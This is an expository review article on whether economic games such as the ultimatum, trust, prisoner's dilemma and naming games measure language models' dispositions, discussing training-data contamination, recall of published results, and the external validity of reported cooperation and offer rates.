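# Do Classic Economic Games Measure the Dispositions of Language Models? Training-Data Contamination and External Validity

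## The games and what a model's move could mean

Economic games are short decision problems with fixed rules, in which each player's payment depends on their own choices and the other players'. Researchers use them to study fairness, trust and cooperation under controlled conditions. *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists, traces their use in psychology to the 1950s (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021). Since about 2022, researchers have also given the games to large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word across large amounts of text. They have interpreted the models' moves as signs of how fair, trusting or cooperative the models are.

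Researchers hope to find a *disposition* in a model's moves, meaning a stable tendency to choose in a certain way that holds across wordings and situations and responds to what is at stake. Training text makes it doubtful that the moves reveal one, because textbooks, journal articles, encyclopedias and blogs describe the games and their results at length, and models learn from such text. A model that offers another player 40 points out of 100 may be giving weight to the other player's payoff, or it may be repeating the human average reported in the literature. Researchers speak of *contamination* when a model's training text contains the test itself, its known results or commentary on them.

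Each game has an equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Economists usually work it out by assuming that players care only about their own money. Thielmann and colleagues point out that game theory does not require this assumption, since a player who gives up money to benefit someone else can be rational. The games became famous because people's choices differ from what this simplification predicts.

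### Dividing money

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say 100 points. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares; otherwise, both receive nothing. Economists solve the game backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about points accepts any positive offer, because 1 point is better than 0. A proposer who foresees this and also cares only about points offers 1 and keeps 99.

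People offer far more. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% of the sum and an average rejection rate of 16.2%. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 participants in Japan. The 40% figure is thus an average of averages, and the researchers had no information on how offers varied within each study. They also excluded experiments with no real money at stake, which matters when comparing the figure with the offer of a model that plays for no money.

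In the *dictator game*, one player divides the 100 points and the other cannot refuse, so a player who wants only points keeps all 100. The usual human benchmark, giving of about 28%, comes from Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies). Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed it in 2014 and found it sound, except that people give less when the rules also let dictators take money from the other player, an effect Engel had not detected. Milinski (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Economic Games*, writes instead that dictators divide the money equally most of the time, citing a single paper on how an audience affects sharing. Engel's benchmark is safer because it averages many experiments, though a model may well have learned from both kinds of statement.

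In the *trust game*, a trustor and a trustee each start with a sum of money, which was $10 in the experiment that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. The trustor sends any part of it to the trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much or as little as she likes. If the trustor sends all $10, the trustee has $40 and can keep it all. A trustor who expects this sends nothing, and each player ends with $10, although sending everything would have doubled their joint total. *The Trust Game* (2021), a post on the general-interest blog Futility Closet, reports that 30 of the 32 trustors sent money anyway, $5.16 on average. The post also shows that these results have spread beyond academic journals.

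Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, later collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Researchers now use their results as a benchmark, with trustors sending about 50% of what they have and trustees returning about 37% of what is available to them. When the amount sent is tripled, the trustor needs a third back to break even, so sending is barely profitable at that rate. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that trustors lost money on average in the 1995 experiment and in many later ones. Johnson and Mislin also found that people send different amounts when the counterpart is simulated, as it commonly is when a model is tested.

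### Cooperating and outguessing

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the players score as follows, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, so if they play only once, the equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then earns 1, although both would have earned 3 by cooperating.

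Human players cooperate a good deal anyway, but the rate varies. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which presents a test suite that compares models with published human results, uses a range of 20% to 50%. The range comes from *Risk and Temptation* (2018), in which Mengel surveyed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants, mainly to explain why the rates differ. In the table above, the risk of cooperating is getting 0 instead of 1 if the other player defects, and the temptation to defect is getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates. Mengel found that risk best explains the variation across one-shot games, while temptation best explains it across games with a fixed number of rounds. But when economists at Nottingham varied the two separately in one-shot games for *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in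 Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), temptation had the largest effect and risk had no significant effect. In both studies, people's cooperation changed with the payoffs, and a model with a disposition to cooperate should show something similar.

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. In Bin Tareaf's version, four players each receive 20 points and decide how many to put into a common pool, and each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player. The group receives 1.6 points for each point contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so the equilibrium is to contribute nothing. Each player ends with 20 points if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Human groups typically begin by contributing about half the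 endowment and fall towards 15% by the tenth round.

The *11–20 money-request game* measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. Each of two players requests a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it, and a player whose request is exactly one below the other's gets 20 points more. A request of 20 always earns 20. But against someone who requests 20, a request of 19 earns 39; against 19, a request of 18 earns 38; and so on down to 11, which nobody can undercut, so the best reply to it is 20 again. No pair of fixed requests is stable, so in equilibrium players choose at random, requesting 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Against a player who does this, each of the six requests earns 20 points on average and every lower one earns less. In the experiment that Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012, which Bin Tareaf uses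 as his benchmark, the most common request was 17, three steps of undercutting from 20.

### Why researchers gave the games to models

The first researchers to run such experiments on language models, including Horton and Aher et al., wrote in 2022 and 2023 and were largely interested in people. If a model answers as human participants do, a social scientist can try out an experiment on it before paying anyone to take part. Bin Tareaf describes this as a laboratory without recruitment costs. The games suited this purpose because their human results were well established, so researchers could check a model's answers against them.

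Other researchers then used the same games to study the models themselves, asking how a system that may one day negotiate or share work with others is inclined to treat them. This change of purpose affects how to interpret a match with human data. An average offer of 40 looks like success to a researcher who wants a stand-in for human participants, although if the model has merely memorised the published result, the match is no guide to how it will do on a new experiment. A researcher who wants to know the model's own inclinations has reason to be suspicious when its offer exactly matches the best-known number in the literature.

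### Four explanations of an offer of 40

Among the twelve models that Bin Tareaf ran, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B offered an average of 40% of the sum as proposer, with no variation between runs. At least four things could produce such an offer.

The model may have a preference for fairness. This is one kind of *social preference*, the weight a player gives to other people's payoffs or to equality, as opposed to its own payoff. Even from a person, an offer of 40 is weak evidence of such a preference. Milinski notes that responders usually reject offers below 30%. If they refuse an offer of 20 more than half the time and nearly always accept 40, a wholly selfish proposer earns less than 40 points on average by offering 20, and nearly 60 by offering 40. Oosterbeek and colleagues therefore read human offers as a mixture of a taste for fairness and a fear of refusal. The dictator game helps to separate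 the two because the responder can't refuse. Ashraf et al. describe experiments that also use the dictator game to find out how much of the money sent in the trust game reflects an expectation of getting some back. A model with a real preference for fairness should keep giving when the responder loses the right to refuse, offer about the same amount when only the story changes, and adjust its offer when the payoffs change.

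The second possibility is *recall*, in which the model produces the move or result that the literature reports, whatever the payoffs in front of it. One encyclopedia sentence saying that students offer about 40% would be enough, if it recurred often enough in the training text. If a model is recalling, its offer should stay at 40 when the payoffs change but the game still looks familiar, and its giving should drop to about 28 in the dictator game. The drop is weak evidence of recall, because a proposer who is partly fair and partly afraid of refusal would also show it. In a game that nobody has published, the model has no reported move to recall. Researchers dispute how far models recognise these games and whether that recognition amounts to the data leakage that spoils other tests.

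The lack of spread in Qwen2.5-14B's offers is weaker evidence of recall than it seems. Human offers vary because different people make them, but running one model many times is closer to asking one person the same question repeatedly. A person with a settled view of fairness would also give the same answer each time.

A model could also offer 40 out of a habit triggered by the wording, without remembering the ultimatum game. Words such as "share" or "partner" may prompt a generous answer because generous answers tend to follow them in ordinary prose. Developers also train models to be agreeable to people, which may make their offers more generous. If such a habit produces the offer, the offer should change when a researcher rewords the instructions but keeps every payoff the same. The habit should also appear in responses to text that contains the trigger words but no game. A recalled offer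 would stay the same after rewording, as long as the model still recognized the game.

Finally, the model may have misread the rules. It may suppose that a proposer whose offer is refused still keeps the remaining 60. In that case it is in effect playing a dictator game, and its offer of 40 does not show how it would play the intended game. A model that has misread the rules should give wrong answers to plain questions about who gets what, and its offers should change once a worked example makes the rules clear. Researchers have long had the same worry about human participants. Nielsen and colleagues asked in 2021 whether giving in economic games shows real concern for others or only confusion, according to an abstract in ScienceGate's *economic games* listing of papers. One reason to suspect confusion is that participants give money to a computer.

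No single change to the game tells all four explanations apart. Suppose that every point the proposer gives away now becomes two points for the responder. A proposer who wanted to preserve the 60–40 ratio would now offer 25, keeping 75 while the responder gets 50. One who wanted equality would offer 33. One who cared most about the total would offer more than before, because each point given away now adds a point to the total. An offer that stays at exactly 40 therefore counts against a preference for fairness, but it fits recall, habit, or a model that overlooked the doubling. If the researcher instead keeps the payoffs and changes the story, a different offer counts against a stable preference, but it doesn't show whether the new wording broke a habit or prevented recall. An unchanged offer doesn't prove a preference either, since the model may have recognised the game despite the new story.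 The explanations can also combine, as when a model recognises the game, starts from 40 and then adjusts for the payoffs too little or in the wrong direction.

### Measuring a disposition and predicting conduct

According to Thielmann and colleagues, one reason experimenters trust games more than questionnaires is that a choice in a game expresses the very preference the researcher wants to explain, so no long chain of assumptions is needed to connect the choice to the preference. They add that real money discourages players from misrepresenting themselves, because someone who wants to look more generous than she is has to pay for it. The argument is much weaker for language models. The points in a prompt are worth nothing to a model, so it gives up no more by making a generous move than by giving a generous answer on a questionnaire. And if the model may be recalling an answer, the researcher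 has to assume that it understood the game, that it did not copy the answer, and that the wording did not determine its choice.

Results from people already give reason for some caution in interpreting these games. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis by Johnson and Mislin of 84 runs of the trust game, found that changes in experimental procedure accounted for roughly 40% of the variance in the amounts people sent. A large part of the trust measured in people therefore depends on the set-up, even though nobody suspects most participants of having memorised the literature.

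Whether a game measures a disposition is a separate question from whether that disposition shows up in other settings. Researchers call the second question *external validity*, meaning how well a test result predicts conduct outside the test. A model might give real weight to the other player's payoff whenever a prompt presents a sum to divide, but give none when it negotiates a contract for a client. Conversely, a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only because so much of its training text praises cooperation may also be considerate towards other agents on a shared job, because the same text shaped its behaviour there. Its game score would then predict its conduct without measuring any regard for payoffs, and the prediction could fail without warning if the job offered a large enough reward for defecting. Researchers also disagree about how laboratory games relate to people's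 everyday behaviour. Varying a game's rules, words and payoffs can show whether a model's move reflects a disposition, but finding out whether the disposition carries over to other settings requires observing the same model in them.

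## How models play the standard versions

The most direct way to study how a model plays is to give it the *standard version* of a game, which has the same rules, payoffs and wording as textbooks and published experiments. Early results often resembled human play. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) describes a 2023 paper in which Fulin Guo argued that ChatGPT mostly behaved as people do in several games, including the ultimatum game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reviews other early work in which GPT models cooperated more and offered more than equilibrium predicts.

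Four studies from 2026 tested newer models alongside some of the old ones. Across these studies, average ultimatum offers ranged from 2% to 68% of the sum, and cooperation rates ranged from under 2% to over 70%.

### Cooperation with and without a future

Affonso ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games and collected about 827,000 decisions. Each prompt explained the rules in words, listed what had happened in earlier rounds, and asked for a choice between options with neutral labels such as J and F. Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, usually ten, and gave them no goal. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played each other, themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials per pairing. The other nine, which were more expensive, played only scripted opponents, with one trial per pairing. One scripted opponent was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then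 copies the other player's last move.

Affonso's main measure is the share of cooperative moves across ten games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas, three are public goods games, and the rest are less closely related. In one of these, players decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, and neither choice is clearly the cooperative one. Rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the four large Claude models fell between 69% and 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to an average Affonso takes from Mengel's survey, so some models cooperate far less than people and others far more.

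In a ten-round game, unlike in a one-shot game, a player may cooperate now to earn cooperation later. In the first round, all four large Claude models cooperated every time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 90% of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 87% and GPT-5 Nano 2%. In the tenth round, when nobody can reward or punish a move, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 0% and GPT-4.1 to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32%, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models that stay above half value cooperation in itself, but concedes that they may not be using backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first.

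A model's average cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. By Affonso's counts, about 72% of Opus's moves after the first round followed cooperation by the other player. The figure was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was matched against other cheap models such as GPT-5 Nano. Haiku cooperated 40% of the time overall, about 30 points less than Opus. Affonso attributes this gap to Anthropic's training of its more capable models. The difference in opponents probably explains some of it, but not all, since Haiku cooperated only 69% of the time even after its opponent cooperated.

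In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play four social dilemmas with no future rounds. In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, although everyone would do better if all cooperated. The games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, a three-player public goods game, a version of the trust game in which both players move at once, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name prices and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus. The researchers ran every combination of models three times and told each model to maximise its own points.

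Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in these single-shot games. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the models averaged 0.07.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies. Sonnet cooperated in every first round for Affonso but defected for Tewolde and colleagues, who removed the later rounds and told the model to pursue its own points. Their repeated games partly separate the effects of these two changes. When they kept the selfish instruction but added an 80% chance of another round after each one, the average payoff rose to 0.59 and Sonnet's to 0.62. A good deal of the difference therefore comes from the later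 rounds. But Sonnet still cooperated in 32% of Affonso's final rounds, which suggests that the instruction matters too.

A model that defects after being told to maximise its own points has found the dominant move and followed its instructions, so its choice is weak evidence of how much weight it would give the other player without that instruction. GPT-4o's cooperation is also hard to interpret, because in some of its written reasoning it correctly identified the better move and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Some of its apparent goodwill may therefore have been confusion about when randomising helps.

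Earlier papers attributed the decline in cooperation to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Tewolde and colleagues found the same defection in Gemini 3 Flash when it answered without reasoning. They also report that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is either simple or over-represented in training text.

### Dividing money

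Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000. They described the ultimatum game in a few plain sentences without naming it, and asked for an amount and a reason. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. They repeated every combination 50 times (100 in early runs). In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the model would accept as responder, its *rejection threshold*.

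| Model | Average offer | Average rejection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B's mean offer comes closest to the human average of 40%, but only because high offers in one role and low offers in another average out. The researchers estimate that, for a $10 sum, the model offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI and about 20% when it advised a person. The overall mean therefore suggests a human-like fairness that the model showed in neither role.

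Models are not always consistent across the two roles either. When the DeepSeek model advised a person who was facing an AI, it recommended offers below the minimum it accepted as a responder. A copy of the same model would have rejected those offers, leaving the person with nothing.

Araujo and Uhlig consider a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy answers from the experimental literature, but dismiss it in a footnote because they see little sign of it in the models' stated reasons. This is weak evidence because, as they warn, a stated reason doesn't establish how a model arrived at its offer, and a model that had absorbed a published result would not necessarily cite it.

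*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares how ten models play the two games, using instructions from a 2011 experiment in villages in north-east India. Those instructions spell out the equilibrium argument for the smallest possible offer, and people who read them offered 19% on average, less than half the usual 40%. The researchers asked the models to respond as if they were human and to return only a number. They varied the sum from 20 to 200,000 rupees and the player's starting wealth between two levels, and ran each condition 150 times, which gave 3,000 answers per model.

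The table gives average shares over the four sums that the villagers also faced, with the models labelled as Polachek and colleagues label them.

| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 4% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | 37% |
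| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% |

A proposer who fears refusal should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. By Polachek and colleagues' count, only five of the ten models did so: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4 gave away half the money when the other player had no say and less than a quarter when that player could refuse. The researchers interpret such lower offers as a failure to understand how the possibility of refusal changes the game. The models may instead have followed the argument for a minimal offer in the instructions, which is longer in the ultimatum game. Fairness doesn't explain the lower offers under either interpretation, because a preference for fairness gives no reason to offer less to someone who can refuse.

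The two newest models from OpenAI and Google raise the opposite suspicion. GPT-5.1 averaged 45% in the ultimatum game and 31% in the dictator game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 38% and 24%. These are close to the best-known human averages of 40% and 28%, even though people who read this particular text offered only 19%. Recalling the general literature would produce such numbers, but so would a mixture of fairness and fear of refusal. The match is also loose, since GPT-5.1's dictator gifts ranged from 13% to 46% depending on the sum being divided.

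DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, so its use of the literature is easier to see. Polachek and colleagues print two examples for a sum of 20 rupees. In both, the model identified the ultimatum game, which the instructions never name, and recalled that people often reject offers below about 20%. In the second, it also put the average offer in the classic game at "around 30-40%". It offered 5 rupees both times, although its most common offer across all runs was 1 rupee. Two examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that the model can use published results in its reasoning. The prompt had asked for a human-like answer, and considering what people do is a reasonable way to give one.

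### Change from one generation to the next

Affonso describes OpenAI's models as growing steadily less cooperative and Google's as growing more cooperative. The claim about OpenAI rests on a sequence that starts with GPT-4o Mini and ends with GPT-5 Nano, so the models differ in size as well as age. The trend is less clear among models of similar size.

| Model line | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
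|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50%, GPT-4.1 39%, GPT-5 6% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15%, GPT-5 2% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8%, 2.5 29%, 3 57% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56%, 3.1 36% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69%, 4.6 71% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70%, 4.6 72% |

OpenAI's small models lost almost all their cooperation. Cooperation in its full-size models fell by more than half, then recovered most of the loss in a single version. Cooperation rose in Google's Flash line but fell 20 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Anthropic's large models held steady, and Affonso's data cover just two versions of each. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell about eightfold and defection roughly doubled, from 50% to 94%. These figures do not support Affonso's warning that a company switching between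 those two models would get one that defects 33 times as often.

In the ultimatum game, the drift is in the opposite direction. Polachek and colleagues found that offers from OpenAI's models rose from 23% with GPT-4 to 34% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5.1, while offers from Google's models rose from 2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 38% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exact versions are uncertain, because their list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 where they write GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 where they write Opus 4.1. Still, their full-size GPT-5 model offered 45% after being told that a tiny offer would earn it the most, far more than the 7.5% that Araujo and Uhlig found with GPT-5 mini.

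The early reports of generous, human-like play therefore don't describe a lasting trait of language models, but it would be just as misleading to say that newer models are more selfish. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested under a selfish instruction no longer cooperate in single-shot dilemmas. In other settings, the direction of change depends on the developer, the size of the model and the game.

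### Which part of the literature?

Ultimatum offers do not cluster near 40% across developers, as they would if every model simply repeated one human average. Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation, though this rests on descriptive summaries of a few models per company. OpenAI's models alone cooperate at rates from 1.5% to 54%, most of the range for all 25 models. Anthropic's large models are the clearest case of one developer's models behaving alike.

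The spread is still consistent with another form of recall, because the literature on these games contains more than the human averages. It also contains the equilibrium solutions, tit for tat, and the theory that a selfish player should cooperate to build a reputation and then defect at the end. Several of Affonso's types look like these strategies. GPT-5 Nano plays the equilibrium, Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit for tat, and Gemini 3 Pro plays the reputation strategy, defecting in round ten. The models' written explanations also fit this reading. GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" 2.7 times per thousand words and "fairness" 0.2 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 used them 0.9 and 4.7 times. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant could determine which strategy a model reproduces.

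A capable model could also work out any of these strategies from the rules. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, GPT-5 mini justified one ultimatum offer by arguing that a rational responder accepts anything above zero, so 1% is enough. It could have memorised that argument or reasoned its way to it. GPT-5 mini was at least consistent, since it also cooperated only 6% of the time in Affonso's study. But a settled concern for its own payoff and a habit of recalling the equilibrium would both produce that consistency, because they lead to the same move in a standard version.

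Agreement between models is no easier to interpret. Affonso finds that they differ little in games of coordination and calculation, and attributes this to the logic and mathematics they all learned from similar text. They would also agree if they had all memorized the solutions. Affonso's solution to at least one of the calculation games also needs checking. Affonso's rules for the 11–20 game pay both players if their requests sum to 20 or less, which cannot happen because each must ask for at least 11. Otherwise the lower request wins, so the equilibrium is 11, not the 15 that Affonso gives.

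Some results are hard to explain by recall. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B offered more than 60% on average, while people offer about 40% on average and most often propose an equal split. Araujo and Uhlig think these offers may come from training on human ratings, which rewards politeness, but they did not test this. Their models' explanations suggest that misunderstanding is at least part of the cause, since some describe a lopsided gift as a Nash equilibrium or cite tit for tat in a one-round game. Recall explains Llama 3.3 70B's play in Affonso's games even less well. It cooperated 14% of the time after the other player cooperated and 22% after the other player defected, which matches no known strategy.

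The same model's results also show how hard it is to infer one general disposition from several games. It cooperated in only 20% of its moves in Affonso's study, yet its trust score was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the Anthropic average of 0.57. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, it gave another AI nearly everything. Someone who saw only one of these results might call the model selfish, trusting or recklessly generous, depending on the result. Affonso planned versions with cover stories, stated goals and assigned personalities, which might have shown whether such patterns survive a change of wording, but did not run them at scale.

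## The data-leakage argument and whether models recognise the games

The literature on these games contains human averages, equilibrium solutions and named strategies, so a researcher can find a published counterpart for almost any move a model makes. On these grounds, *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes a general argument against treating such moves as the model's own. The paper criticises an experiment on how groups of models come to share a convention, and the experimenters published a reply the same year.

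### The naming game and the argument against it

In a *naming game*, players meet in random pairs, each picks a name from a list, and both score if the names match. No player sees the whole group, yet groups of people in laboratory experiments come to share one name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play the game. The ten names were letters, reshuffled every time so that no letter gained from being listed first. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a two-player game, listed the agent's last five encounters, and asked for the move that would maximise its own points, but did not mention a wider group.

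Groups of agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models all settled on a single letter, most within about 15 rounds. Groups also developed a bias that individual agents didn't show at the start. When the only letters were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 70B with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split, yet groups of them favoured M. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. After failing with both letters, agents that had played M first went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q first went back to Q only 45% of the time. When agents that always used a rival letter were added, a large enough minority of them could overturn an established convention.

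Barrie and Törnberg argue that a model can recognise a coordination game from the prompt, and that its training data describes players in such games repeating choices that worked and groups converging. A model that merely reproduced these descriptions would converge, but so would agents that were working out a convention. They conclude that convergence can't distinguish between the two.

The easiest way to assess this argument is with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 should not change a researcher's opinion. In an invented example, a researcher studying ultimatum offers thinks recall and a preference for fairness are equally likely, and expects an offer of about 40% with probability 0.8 from a recalling model and 0.7 from a fair-minded one. If the model offers 40%, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about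 1.14, and the researcher's confidence in recall rises from 50% to 53%. Another thousand runs would measure the offer more precisely but would hardly change that confidence, because both explanations predict the same offer. Telling them apart requires an experiment in which they predict different moves.

### What the reply answers

Barrie and Törnberg also made the narrower objection that the simulation's code makes agents drop their other names after a match, so repeating the matched name is trivial. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. In their view, the open question is how pairs that have settled on different names come to share one group-wide convention.

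To support the leakage argument, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a successful choice should be repeated. Fewer, though still many, predicted convergence.

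These answers are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. Asking about known theories prompts a model to name one. A model can answer the question about the best move without recalling the game, since anyone who reads that a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50 can see the case for repeating a match. The GPT-4.1 answer that Barrie and Törnberg print names the broad family of coordination games, not the naming game itself, as they acknowledge.

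Flint Ashery and colleagues then changed the end of the question to ask whether the model was playing against one player or a whole population. Every model they tested always answered one player. So a model that correctly predicted "global" convergence was predicting that two players would settle on the same choice. Published work on the naming game is mostly about populations, so the agents were unlikely to be following that literature.

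The remembered two-player advice would not have been enough to produce agreement either. Suppose every agent keeps its letter after a match and copies its partner's after a mismatch, as Llama 3.1 almost always did after its first encounter. When an agent using Q meets one using M, they swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter never changes and the group never agrees. The real groups did agree, so the agents must have been responding to more of their history than the last encounter.

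The game's symmetry also supports the reply, because published papers may teach a model that groups converge but not that they converge on M. The minority experiments support it too, though not quite for the reason the reply gives. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that a scripted model would ignore the rival letter, but a model that had learned to adjust after failing to match would also have switched. The sizes of the minorities are better evidence. Human experiments put the tipping point at about 25% of the group. A model repeating that figure would not produce the results found here, where the minority needed ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter, and groups of Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker letter with no minority present.

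A later experiment suggests a further explanation that neither side stressed: agents may agree because they already prefer the same name, without recalling the experiment or negotiating much. Bin Tareaf ran the naming game on twelve small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and ten of them usually formed conventions. In six, the group agreed as early as his test could detect. After he gave each agent its own order of names, the models that still converged reliably took longer but settled on the same name as one another, so they seem to have shared a preference for it. Flint Ashery and colleagues had seen something similar when they offered the whole alphabet and groups always converged on A, which individual agents already preferred.

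The reply is least reassuring about bargaining games. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they chose the naming game, a coordination game, partly because it has no well-known answer for a model to repeat, unlike the ultimatum game. They add in a footnote that they informally tried the ultimatum game in early 2024 and that most models, when asked, replied that they had based their choices on the existing literature. Models' accounts of their own choices are weak evidence, but the two sides disagree much less about the ultimatum game than about the naming game.

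### What a model may have read

"The model has read about this game" can mean at least four things, and each would affect its play differently.

A model may have read a game's rules in its training data. This is mostly harmless, because participants need to know the rules anyway and experimenters explain them to people. It is a problem when the rules in the prompt differ from the usual ones and the model still plays the familiar version.

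A model's training data may include the results from human players, such as the average ultimatum offer of 40%. Barrie and Törnberg's argument applies most directly to this kind of contamination.

A model may have read advice on how to play, such as the textbook argument for making a tiny ultimatum offer or the many recommendations of tit for tat. If it follows this advice, it will look selfish in one game and reciprocal in another, without matching the human data in either. The reply defends the naming game by citing Fontana, Pierri and Aiello's *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) as evidence that models in the prisoner's dilemma do not behave like typical people or like rational agents. This is evidence against recall of human averages, but weaker evidence on recall of advice.

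The remaining possibility is that the model was trained on papers about language models playing these games. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) had GPT models play the ultimatum game and a five-round prisoner's dilemma and explain their choices, early enough for the results to be in many later models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg reprint the naming-game prompt in full, next to the claim that models recognise it. A model trained on such papers could learn how language models are supposed to play. We don't know how strongly this affects their moves, but the risk grows with every published experiment, and researchers cannot remove it by choosing an obscure human study.

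These distinctions also change the likelihood ratio. The earlier example assumed that a recalling model would almost certainly recall the human average. If it is instead equally likely to recall the average or the equilibrium solution, the probability of a 40% offer under recall falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The ratio becomes 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, so a 40% offer now slightly favours fairness. Anyone who explains a result by recall therefore has to say what the model recalled, because an explanation that fits a 1% offer equally well gains little support from a 40% offer.

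### How often models recognise the experiment

Researchers test whether models recognise these games with a *recognition probe*, a separate question to the model about which known game or experiment a set of instructions describes. The largest such test is in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulated social experiments from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for such experiments. One is unawareness, which means that the agents should not know the hypothesis, the design or how the researcher will judge the outcome.

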